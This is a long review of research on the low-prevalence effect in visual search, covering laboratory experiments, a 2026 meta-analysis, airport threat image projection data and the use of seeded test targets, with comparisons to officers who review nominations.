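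The ten volunteers who could correct themselves did so by pressing the escape key during the next trial. In their first answers, they missed 8% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 27% at 2%. After corrections, the miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. About 94% of the corrections fixed a miss.

The ten volunteers who could not make corrections showed signs of the same thing. Their answers just before a rare tool they missed were 231 milliseconds faster than their answers just before one they found. After a miss they slowed down by 161 milliseconds, even though the experiment gave no feedback, so they must have noticed at least some of their mistakes.

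Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage, in which the low-prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this work and a 2016 experiment as failures to replicate Fleck and Mitroff's result. Even in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the miss rate after corrections rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. With ten people who each saw 20 of the rarest targets, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

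The two sides may both be right about the images they used. Fleck and Mitroff's tools lay in plain view, whereas a gun in a suitcase may be under a hairdryer. *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) compared an easy search, in which the target stood out, with a hard one. Making people wait before they could answer removed the effect in the easy search but not in the hard one. This makes sense if people miss easy targets because they answer too fast, and miss hard ones because they stop searching too soon or fail to recognise what they see.

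Speed probably matters too. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, and airport screeners take about three to five seconds per image. Radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty keypresses explain radiologists' misses. By the same reasoning, hasty keypresses should be a problem for an officer who reviews a nomination every few seconds, and a much smaller one for an officer who spends several minutes on each.

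### Criterion and sensitivity across 29 publications

The most comprehensive summary of the low-prevalence effect is a meta-analysis that Caruso and colleagues published in July 2026. They combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. For each comparison, they calculated the differences in criterion and sensitivity as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

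People set a stricter criterion when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46), which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The effect varied a lot between studies, and Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a g anywhere from −3.50 to −0.10. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, CI −0.11 to 0.37). Neither the type of image nor the searcher's professional experience significantly affected the shift in criterion.

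The true effect may be closer to zero than −1.80. Less precise studies, which tend to be small, reported larger shifts in criterion, a pattern that can arise when striking results are published and others are not. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, but the pattern is consistent with both. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not give enough data. Missing results might well reduce the estimate, but they would have to be very different from the published ones to reverse its direction.

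In the meta-analysis, larger gaps in prevalence went with larger shifts in criterion, and the relationship was roughly linear. Extending that line to very rare targets would be wrong. Lowering prevalence from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap from 50% by less than one percentage point, so the line implies almost no further shift. But the formula for the best criterion implies a rise of 0.92 for an observer with a d′ of 2.5, and the results from Airport Scanner also suggest a substantial effect. Most of the low prevalences in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, too narrow a range to show whether the relationship is linear or logarithmic.

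The finding that sensitivity stays the same should be interpreted more carefully than it usually is, because it depends on d′, which assumes that the bell curves for targets and non-targets are equally wide. Under this assumption, a change of criterion moves z(H) and z(F) by the same amount. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite studies suggesting that z(H) moves by only 0.6 for every 1.0 that z(F) moves. They describe d_a, a measure based on that slope, as more valid for such inspection tasks.

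Measuring sensitivity with d′ can hide a real loss of sensitivity. If a screener with 85% hits and 10% false alarms became strict enough to cut false alarms to 1%, the change of criterion alone would reduce hits to about 66%, assuming a slope of 0.6. If hits actually fell to 50%, d′ would be almost the same as before, and a researcher would report unchanged sensitivity. Yet the screener would miss 16 more targets in every hundred than the stricter criterion explains. Early quitting could produce such a loss, because people can't recognise a target in a part of the image they never looked at. The meta-analysis therefore strongly supports a change of criterion, but it does not rule out that people also search less thoroughly.

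### Feedback and the opposite effect

Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger than in experiments without feedback, though the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86. They ran 24 analyses of this kind, so one or two significant results could be expected by chance, but they had predicted this one, and several individual experiments agree with it.

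In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had volunteers look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback after every trial, 106 people missed more targets at the lower prevalence and answered "absent" sooner. Without feedback, 98 other people showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they gave more false alarms when targets were less common, the reverse of the usual pattern.

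Cox connects that reversal with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rarer. Levari and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by showing people items from a continuous range, one at a time and without feedback. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. When unethical research proposals became rare, people began to reject proposals they would previously have thought acceptable. An officer who rarely sees an invalid nomination might likewise become stricter about borderline ones.

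Lyu and colleagues showed in 2021 that the direction of such a change can depend on feedback. People became more willing to put things in the rare category when they got no feedback, and less willing when they did, as in the low-prevalence effect. A likely reason is that people who keep answering "absent" without feedback may start to worry about missing targets and relax their criterion to compensate, while people who are told "correct" after nearly every "absent" learn that targets are rare.

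In searches for real-world targets, removing feedback eliminates the shift more often than it reverses it. The shift disappeared in the road task, and Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on cancerous blood cells in which neither experts nor novices became reliably stricter or laxer without feedback. With pictures of skin lesions, people did broaden what they counted as a target, but only slightly.

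Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers showed a large effect even without feedback, but they saw a notice before each set of trials saying that targets would be rare. This suggests that expectations matter more than feedback itself. The effects of misleading feedback fit this idea. In a 2012 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people who were wrongly told that they had missed some targets found more of the real ones, but also gave more false alarms. In 2025, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in a mammogram task, which made participants more willing to report a target at low prevalence.

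Delayed feedback is closer to what happens in many jobs, where people might get a summary at the end of a week. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of summaries given after a block of trials, but all six comparisons behind that finding came from a single publication.

An approving officer seldom learns whether a decision was right, so the experiments without feedback may be the better guide, and they suggest a smaller effect than the well-known laboratory figures. But the officer may know from colleagues, or from the analysts' good record, that invalid nominations are rare, and this knowledge could have the same effect as the on-screen notice in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Prevalence-induced concept change offers limited protection, because it makes people readier to object to something doubtful they have noticed but does not help them catch a problem in a photograph they never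 opened.

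## Threat image projection at airports: inserting and scoring fictional threats

Nearly all the regular feedback airport screeners get on rare threats comes from threat image projection (TIP), which shows them fictional threats and tells them after each one whether they found it. Airports use the recorded answers to judge individual screeners, and researchers use them to study attention on the job. Both uses depend on how realistic the images look, how many tests each screener takes and what the software fails to record.

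### The route of a fictional pistol

Threat image projection inserts X-ray pictures of threats, such as a pistol, from a library into the X-ray images of passengers' cabin bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport with two such libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each held about 1,000 pictures, at least 600 of them showing home-made bombs and the rest guns, knives and other prohibited items. Every object appeared in four pictures from different angles, so each library covered only about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

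At this airport, the software aimed to put a fictional item into 2.9% of bags. It chooses the pistol, the bag and the position at random, then has to blend the pistol into the picture of the rucksack. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that realistic colour and brightness depend on the material and density of the pistol and everything that overlaps with it. The software must also process both pictures identically, for instance by sharpening the edges of the pistol as much as those of the passenger's shoes.

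A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the image contained a fictional item. If it did, the screener has to inspect the image of the rucksack again with the pistol removed, since the passenger may have packed a real weapon as well. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who fails to report the pistol within a set time sees a message about the miss. Buser and colleagues describe the second inspection only for fictional items that the screener reports, but it seems just as necessary after a miss, because the pistol may have covered part of the real contents.

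A screener who reports a bag and gets a message that it contains no fictional item may relax and assume the bag is harmless, but the same message would appear if they had just found a real bomb. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

For hold baggage, which passengers check in, systems can instead display a prerecorded image of an entire bag between the images of real ones, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The image doesn't correspond to a real bag, so nobody has to inspect one again. The method works because hold-baggage screeners often sit where they cannot see the luggage. A cabin-baggage screener next to the machine would notice that a bag on the screen was not on the belt.

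| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| What the system inserts | A fictional item in the image of a real bag | A prerecorded image of a whole bag |
| What happens to the real bag after a hit | The screener inspects it again without the item | No real bag is involved |
| Position of the threat | Random | Fixed in advance, so experts can check it |
| Harmless test images | Not possible | Possible |

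Screeners log in under their own names or numbers, so the system can attribute each hit or miss to a person. Airports and authorities often add up the results every six months. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, many airports follow EU rules that require screeners whose hit rate is too low to take further computer-based training and pass a test before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

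### Insertion rates and legal duties

According to Buser and colleagues, systems usually insert fictional items into 1% to 4% of passenger bags. Hofer and Schwaninger studied a cabin baggage system that inserted one item for every 50 bags and a hold baggage system that inserted one image for every 30. Half of the hold system's images were harmless, so a fictional bomb appeared about once in 60 bags.

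These rates are far above the rate of real bombs but still low by laboratory standards. TIP therefore raises the prevalence of threats a screener sees from almost zero to roughly the level at which volunteers in experiments miss many targets. The rates alone don't show whether the added threats help screeners detect real ones.

In the EU, TIP is one of several measures that a country can include in its aviation security plan, alongside searching a set percentage of bags by hand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the public rules on airport security, but the European Commission puts measures with sensitive security information in a separate decision that it does not publish. The equipment chapter, *Security Equipment* (2020), allows authorities to share classified information with manufacturers only on a need-to-know basis.

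Since 2024, the UK has required official approval for any picture library for cabin-baggage machines that detect explosives automatically, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Threat Image Projection*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, assesses the libraries for the government. The library's owner must change 10% of the images to renew an approval. The Department for Transport publishes a list of approved libraries, *Threat image projection library software*.

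Adoption in the US was uneven. *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003), a report to Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs passenger screening, was not using TIP at the time. The TSA planned to activate it fully, with many more images than before. It later required airports to send their TIP results to a national database, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found incomplete results for every year it examined. The gaps made the data less useful for improving training. In October 2016 the TSA issued a directive and a handbook with new procedures for collecting the results.

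The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines a TIP system as an evaluation tool that periodically shows operators fictional threat images. The definition appears in the rules on sensitive security information, so the US presumably restricts at least some details of these systems.

Secrecy also limits what researchers publish. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analysed TIP results from a large European airport, but its graphs of hit rates omit the percentages. More recent papers give hit rates, usually without naming the airport. This caution is sensible because a published list of the items and angles that screeners miss would help smugglers.

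### How screeners recognise a fake

Screeners told the sociologist Chiara Bassetti that they recognised some TIP images because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues set out to measure how common such images were.

The researchers first interviewed nine screeners. Five had noticed badly placed or aligned items, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or one at 45 degrees among neatly packed belongings. Four complained about scenarios that no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. None had noticed clues outside the picture, such as a short delay while the computer worked.

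Another 51 screeners then rated 600 TIP images from their own airport, with at least 12 people rating each image. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. The sample contained more missed items than normal, so Riz à Porta and colleagues corrected the percentages for this.

| Problem | All images | Item in a bag | Item among loose things in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely placement | 17% | 3% | 37% |
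| Artificial alignment | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these artefacts | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any artefact or unrealistic scenario | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Most of the problem lies in the trays. A tray with a jacket, a wallet and a laptop offers few places to hide a bomb, and the random positioning takes no account of that. In a full suitcase, it is often impossible to tell which object lies above another, so almost any position looks plausible. (The paper puts 58% of the items in trays, but its overall percentages make more sense if 58% were in bags.)

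Screeners made few complaints about the colour, size, resolution and edges of the fictional threats. This is slightly weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because hardly any screener has seen a real bomb in an X-ray image and knows what colour it should be. Screeners may also respond to flaws they do not consciously notice.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), tested how much artefacts help screeners detect fictional threats. Eighty-three screeners searched the same 600 images for threats, and each image also appeared without its fictional item. Poor alignment made screeners about 6.5 percentage points more likely to detect an item. Unlikely placement had no detectable effect.

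About one image in six had an alignment problem, so the effect on the average score is small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without these problems the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. However, their model does not measure unrealistic scenarios separately, and a gun on top of a purse is probably easy to find even if the software has drawn it perfectly.

Putting more fictional items into bags would make the images more realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues would still put some into trays, because screeners might otherwise learn that trays are safe and stop searching them properly. Using prerecorded images of whole bags would also solve most of the problem, and this may become practical for cabin baggage as airports move screening into separate rooms where screeners can't see the belt.

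### Why about 100 tests are needed

A screener's hit rate depends on skill and on luck, since one person may get several obvious pistols while another gets a thin knife seen edge-on. In testing theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_e)

Here σ²_T is the variance of people's true scores and σ²_e is the variance due to measurement error. A reliability of 0 means the scores are pure chance, and 1 means they contain no error.

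Hofer and Schwaninger estimated the reliability of screeners' test scores by checking whether people who did well on odd days also did well on even days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 with one month and 0.94 with sixteen.

The cabin-baggage screeners found nearly all of the fictional items, so their scores differed little. The images they saw also varied more, because each item landed in a random position in a random bag. The hold system used 64 bombs, each in the same eight bags, which experts had rated for difficulty. Hofer and Schwaninger could not tell how much each of these differences contributed. They also grouped the data by time, so their results do not show how many tests a screener needs.

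Buser and colleagues answered that question with 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 cabin-baggage screeners over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results at random and checked whether reliability grew with the number of tests as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

r_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The formula fitted the data well. In the first half-year, 93 fictional items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of items should raise the reliability to 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.82. The next table gives the number of items needed at different stages of the study.

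| Half-year | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 |

The recommendation of about 100 items comes from the first five half-years, when screeners detected fewer than 90% of the items on average. That number gives a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups or get a first impression of a screener. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 211 items even in those half-years, and about a quarter of the screeners did not get that many in six months.

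Later in the study, the same number of tests gave a less reliable ranking of screeners. Measurement error fell, but the differences between screeners shrank faster as more of them approached a perfect score. They may have become better at finding threats or just learned to recognize the images, and the data can't separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

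At an insertion rate of 2.9%, a screener has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 fictional items. The average screener in the study saw 345 items in six months, so seeing 100 took between seven and eight weeks. An officer who reviews far fewer nominations could take years to reach that number. Tests that stop as soon as the evidence is clear are therefore more attractive for such officers.

### The range around one person's score

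Reliability describes how well a test ranks people. To judge how good one screener is, an airport should look at the range of hit rates that could plausibly have produced that screener's score.

Suppose a screener detects 80 of 100 fictional items. Let p be the share they would detect over a very long run of similar tests. The standard error of a score from 100 tests is √[p(1 − p)/100], and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The plausible values of p are therefore those for which

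|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/100]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation with solutions of about 0.711 and 0.867, so the 95% range for this screener, called the Wilson interval, is about 71% to 87%. It extends slightly further below 80% than above it because a score cannot exceed 100%.

The same calculation for other numbers of tests shows how slowly the range narrows.

| Fictional items shown | Detected | 95% range |
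|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 345 | 276 | 75% to 84% |

If the airport sent everybody who scored below 75 out of 100 for retraining, a screener whose long-run hit rate is 80% would fail about 9% of the time through bad luck. One whose long-run rate is 70% would pass about 16% of the time. With several hundred screeners, an airport would make both mistakes regularly.

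The random choice of items doesn't invalidate the calculation, because the luck of getting easy or hard images is part of the chance variation it covers. But the calculation assumes that the screener's ability stays the same throughout the period. It also applies only to fictional threats, and real ones may be harder to find.

### Angle, overlap and clutter

A threat could be hard to find because of the angle from which the X-ray machine views it, the objects over or under it, or the complexity of the bag as a whole. Schwaninger and colleagues compared the effects of these three factors in a sample of 16,329 TIP results from about 700 cabin-baggage screeners.

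The difficulty of the item in the view shown mattered most, followed by superposition, the degree to which other objects overlap the item. Opaque areas in the bag had a small effect. Clutter and bag size had no significant effect.

TIP data have a weakness here because nobody controls which items appear in which bags. The software also seems to abandon some insertions, probably more often in small bags, so those bags may be underrepresented. Schwaninger and colleagues therefore gave 200 screeners at five European sites a computer test in which 1,024 bags appeared both with and without a threat.

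This test let Schwaninger and colleagues calculate sensitivity (d′) as well as hits. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.70 with view difficulty, 0.58 with superposition, 0.22 with opacity and 0.05 with clutter. The figure for view difficulty is partly circular, because they defined view difficulty by how hard the screeners had found each item in each view. Hours of computer-based training also correlated strongly with sensitivity, at 0.63.

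In their 2025 follow-up, Riz à Porta and colleagues offer an explanation for why clutter matters so little. In their model, complex bags make threats harder to find mainly because more objects overlap with the threat, so a pistol in a clear corner of a messy suitcase may be fairly easy to see.

Averaging over many random images evens out these differences, which is one reason a score needs so many tests. Using images of known difficulty is more efficient, but someone must first establish that difficulty from expert ratings or the miss rates of earlier screeners.

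### Do the scores predict detection of real items?

A reliable TIP score could still measure the wrong thing. Its validity is the extent to which it measures the ability to find real prohibited items. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but gives the wrong weight, although it still ranks people correctly.

Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests. Auditors hid guns, knives, bombs and other items in baggage, and screeners found 79% of them. The researchers compared each covert test with the same screener's TIP results from the six months before and after, and allowed for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine.

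An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate went with about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. From the average pass rate of 79%, this corresponds to a rise to about 85%. TIP scores therefore predict detection of real items, but they leave most of a screener's chance of missing one unexplained.

Mitroff and colleagues reported in 2017 that TIP scores and covert test results correlated at 0.31 in one data set and did not correlate in another. The newer study is much larger, but it covers one airport, and each screener took only two or three covert tests on average.

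Hit rates were higher for TIP than for covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of fictional items probably detects fewer than 90% of real ones. TIP seems better at ranking screeners than at measuring their true detection rates. Covert tests are also imperfect, since airport staff choose the items and hiding places, and a determined attacker may choose better ones.

The two measures may also agree because both count only hits. A screener who sends a large share of bags for a hand search will do well on both, even if they are poor at telling weapons from harmless items. The results show that TIP usefully identifies screeners who catch more prohibited items, but not that those screeners have greater sensitivity.

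### Why false alarms go unscored

An airport would need each screener's false-alarm rate to separate sensitivity from criterion, but cabin-baggage systems do not provide it. They record any alarm on a bag without a fictional item as a "non-TIP alarm", and only some of these alarms are mistakes. The screener may have found a real knife, which is a hit, or noticed a bottle over the liquid limit or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out.

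The hand search usually reveals which of these it was, but that result doesn't go into the TIP record. The system Buser and colleagues studied gave only total counts of rejected bags. The one Hofer and Schwaninger studied did not record harmless bags that a screener correctly let through, so they had to estimate their number.

In the 2005 study, screeners' non-TIP alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19%. Suppose one screener detects 90% of fictional items and raises alarms on 19% of harmless bags, while another detects 85% and raises alarms on 2%. The first has the better TIP score, but the second is much better at telling threats from harmless objects, with a d′ of 3.1 compared with 2.2.

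Hofer and Schwaninger proposed recording real finds separately and subtracting them from the non-TIP alarms. Hold-baggage systems allow a simpler method: they can insert prerecorded images of bags known to be harmless, so any alarm on one is false. The drawback is that screeners spend time inspecting bags that are not really there, including some with nothing to find.

### Performance during a session

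TIP results also show whether screeners get worse the longer they look at images. EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, after which a screener must take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) thinks the limit probably comes from classic vigilance experiments rather than from research on baggage screening.

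In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez analysed TIP data from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The hit rate fell by about two percentage points as a session went on, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions in a four-month field study at a European airport. Twenty-two screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint for up to an hour at a time and could stop earlier if they felt tired. They inspected about 250,000 images, more than 6,000 of them with fictional items. Over all sessions, the fall in the hit rate with time was too small to be statistically significant. It did fall when screeners were working through images quickly. (The thesis prints the coefficient for this effect with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since the abstract and the discussion both describe a fall.)

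Screeners could decide when to stop, so the results may make long sessions look safer than they are. Sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average, and anyone still working after 50 minutes was probably doing well that day. People who had to continue for an hour might do worse. Each session also contained only about five fictional items on average, far too few to show when a particular person's attention began to decline.

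As sessions went on, screeners sent fewer bags for a hand search and spent less time on each image. They may have adopted a stricter criterion or given up each search sooner, which would have much the same effect. The study can't distinguish the two without false-alarm rates.

A laboratory study by Buser and colleagues gives some support to the stricter criterion. Seventy-one screeners inspected images for an hour, either without a break or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Sensitivity did not decline in either group. When one image in eight contained a threat, false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes, apparently because the screeners needed time to adjust to how rare threats were. Those who worked without breaks performed as well as the others but reported more distress.

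In the field study, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in hits, compared with only 1.8% for time on task, workload, time of day and the date together. An airport may therefore reduce misses more by finding out which screeners miss the most than by shortening everybody's sessions.

None of these TIP studies follows screeners through a whole working day. The closest evidence is a 2007 laboratory study in which Ghylin and colleagues tested professional screeners over four hours. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth, but a measure of sensitivity did not.

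## Whether inserted targets help people find real ones

Higher scores on inserted threats don't prove that screeners find more real ones. Airports can hardly check this, because nobody knows how many real weapons pass through a checkpoint. In a laboratory, researchers know where every target is, so they can treat some as real and others as inserted, then score people on the real ones alone. Most of the useful evidence comes from these experiments.

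### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe's group had volunteers search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the design. Volunteers first trained on 300 images, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, at 50% prevalence and with feedback. Volunteers missed no larger a share of the weapons outside the bursts than during them.

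The volunteers also gave more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had made them more willing to report a weapon but no better at recognising one. The number of extra false alarms for each extra weapon found depends on how rare the real targets are. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2.5 relaxes their criterion from 1.0 to 0.5. Hits rise from about 60% to 77%, and false alarms from about 1.2% to 4.0%. The screener then raises about eight extra false alarms for each extra weapon found at 2% prevalence, and about 160 at 0.1% prevalence.

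Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested a burst of frequent targets on US security officers, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-ray images. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where the officers did better, and the improvement carried over to the last set.

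*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the officers' criterion became less strict, but that their sensitivity also rose. A 2011 study of cytologists, who look for signs of cervical cancer in cell samples, had the same result. The likely reason is that rarity had reduced sensitivity in these two tasks but not in the 2007 one, so the later bursts could restore some of what was lost. Practice may also have helped the officers, who had already searched four sets of images before the last one.

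*How one block of trials influences the next* reports that prevalence and feedback have persistent effects on decisions about pictures of skin lesions. But in visual search, the influence of a burst fades over a few dozen trials. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on each image, so the influence would last only about two or three minutes, and an airport would have to repeat the bursts all day.

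### Single test items spread through the work

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared presenting test items in a single burst with scattering them through the session. Their 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, with 12 shapes in each display. Each student searched one block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block that added 50 displays with feedback. For some students, the extra displays came in one burst halfway through, and half of them contained a T. For the others, all 50 extra displays contained a T and appeared at random points, each followed by a red circle that marked the T for three seconds.

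Becker and colleagues scored only the 250 ordinary displays in each block. Students found more of the Ts when the block included extra displays, and scattering the extra displays worked about as well as showing them in a burst. Students also took longer to answer "absent", 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76, which suggests a more thorough search. Scattered displays interrupt the work only briefly, and an employer could use them to see when somebody's performance drops.

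All the targets in this experiment were Ts, so the seeds always matched what the students were looking for. Another 160 students therefore looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the displays. Half of the other shapes resembled a T and half an O. One block had 150 displays and the other had 150 plus 50 seeds, and the share of seeds that showed each letter differed between groups. The table shows the change in the hit rate for a letter, in standard deviations, according to how many of the seeds showed it. It also shows how common the letter became in the block with seeds.

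| Share of seeds showing the letter | Letter's prevalence with seeds | Change in hits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16, not significant |
| 20% | 12.5% | +0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | +0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | +0.60 |
| All | 32.5% | +0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the seeds. Seeding made that letter slightly rarer, since it still appeared 15 times but among 200 displays instead of 150.

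This counts against the idea that test items work mainly by keeping people alert, because more alert students should have found more of both letters. The experiment could not show whether accountability helps, since the students lost nothing by missing a letter. A screener who faces retraining after a poor score has more reason to look carefully at every bag. Becker and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which video-recording people during a search improved their detection overall, although the low-prevalence effect remained.

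### What the eyes did

In a third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students searching larger displays of 24 shapes. One letter appeared in 80% of the seeds and the other in 20%. The students found 68.0% of the real targets without seeds and 75.6% with them, so seeding prevented about a quarter of the misses.

If the seeds had raised the quitting threshold, the students should have looked at more shapes before answering "absent". They looked at 16.5 shapes on average without seeds and 16.8 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the seeds had relaxed the criterion for each shape, the students should have rejected fewer of the targets they looked at directly, but that rate didn't change reliably. The share of targets they never looked at did fall, from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the improvement.

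The seeds seem to have changed where the students looked first. In displays without a target, their first dozen or so glances landed more often on shapes that resembled the frequently seeded letter. When most seeds showed an O, for example, students tended to check the Qs before the Ls. This is direct evidence that the seeds guided the students' search, and it explains why the benefit depends on what the seeds look like.

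In the eye-tracking experiment, hits did not improve reliably more for the frequently seeded letter than for the other one, perhaps because there were only 32 students. Becker and colleagues leave open the possibility that seeds make people search longer, since students took longer to answer "absent" in all three experiments without eye tracking.

Real weapons vary much more than two letters do, but seeds don't have to be exact copies of the real targets. The guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were different from those in the ordinary images, and the bursts still helped. In other experiments by Wolfe's group, frequently showing one tool helped people find a different, rare tool, while a water bottle in 44% of the images did nothing for a gun in 1% of them. (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists frequent decoys among the remedies that failed, presumably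 because of results like the one with the bottle.)

Becker and colleagues think that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, but nobody has shown this. Until somebody does, an airport should assume that its picture library mainly helps screeners find threats like the ones in it. Similarly, if every seeded nomination has wrong coordinates, the seeds might not help an officer notice children's bicycles in a photograph.

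### Seeds without feedback

Seeds could help because people learn from the feedback or because the seeds make targets more common. To separate these explanations, Becker and colleagues gave another 81 students the same two-letter search, with one of the two letters appearing in 80% of the seeds. About half of the students got no feedback, so they had no way to tell a seed from a real display.

Across both groups, detection of real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. For the frequently seeded letter, it rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and students without feedback also improved. The increase for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance. A seed without feedback is just an extra target, so much of the benefit seems to come from reversing the low-prevalence effect, with people missing the letter less often because it is more common.

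Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the students who got it found 75.1% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% for the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison includes the block without seeds, in which neither group got feedback, and the improvement from seeding did not differ reliably between the groups. The students with feedback may have been better searchers to begin with. A stronger argument for feedback is that students without it missed about 30% of the seeds, and an unnoticed seed cannot change a searcher's impression of how common targets are.

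Because hits rose without a detectable rise in false alarms, Becker and colleagues suggest that seeding may increase sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare in these experiments that a change of criterion could have gone unnoticed. If the whole improvement in the fourth experiment had come from a looser criterion, false alarms would have risen only from 1% to about 1.5%, or less than one additional false alarm per student. Searches for a T among Ls therefore provide little evidence of how much seeding would increase false alarms in harder searches, where false alarms are common.

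### A heavy dose

The experiments that found a benefit used many seeds. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 25 of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 more displays with Ts raised prevalence from 10% to 25% (75 of 300). To reach 25%, an airport would have to put a fictional threat into one bag in four.

The next table compares the doses in several experiments, including the breast-screening study described below.

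| Experiment | Prevalence without insertions | Prevalence with insertions | Inserted targets per real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage, ten bursts | 2% | 16% | 10 |
| One letter, single burst | 10% | 17% | 1 |
| One letter, scattered seeds | 10% | 25% | 2 |
| Two letters, scattered seeds | 20% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Simulated breast screening | 4% | 44% | 18 |

TIP's usual insertion rate of 1% to 4% is low, but it is many times the rate of real bombs. If detection follows the logarithm of an item's frequency, as it did in Airport Scanner, the ratio between these rates matters more than the difference, and TIP could have a large effect. None of the experiments in the table combined real targets as rare as those at an airport with an insertion rate of a few percent, so this prediction is untested.

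### Catch trials compared with a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on test images. It compared the two arrangements in a laboratory, where volunteers searched for targets at 4% prevalence.

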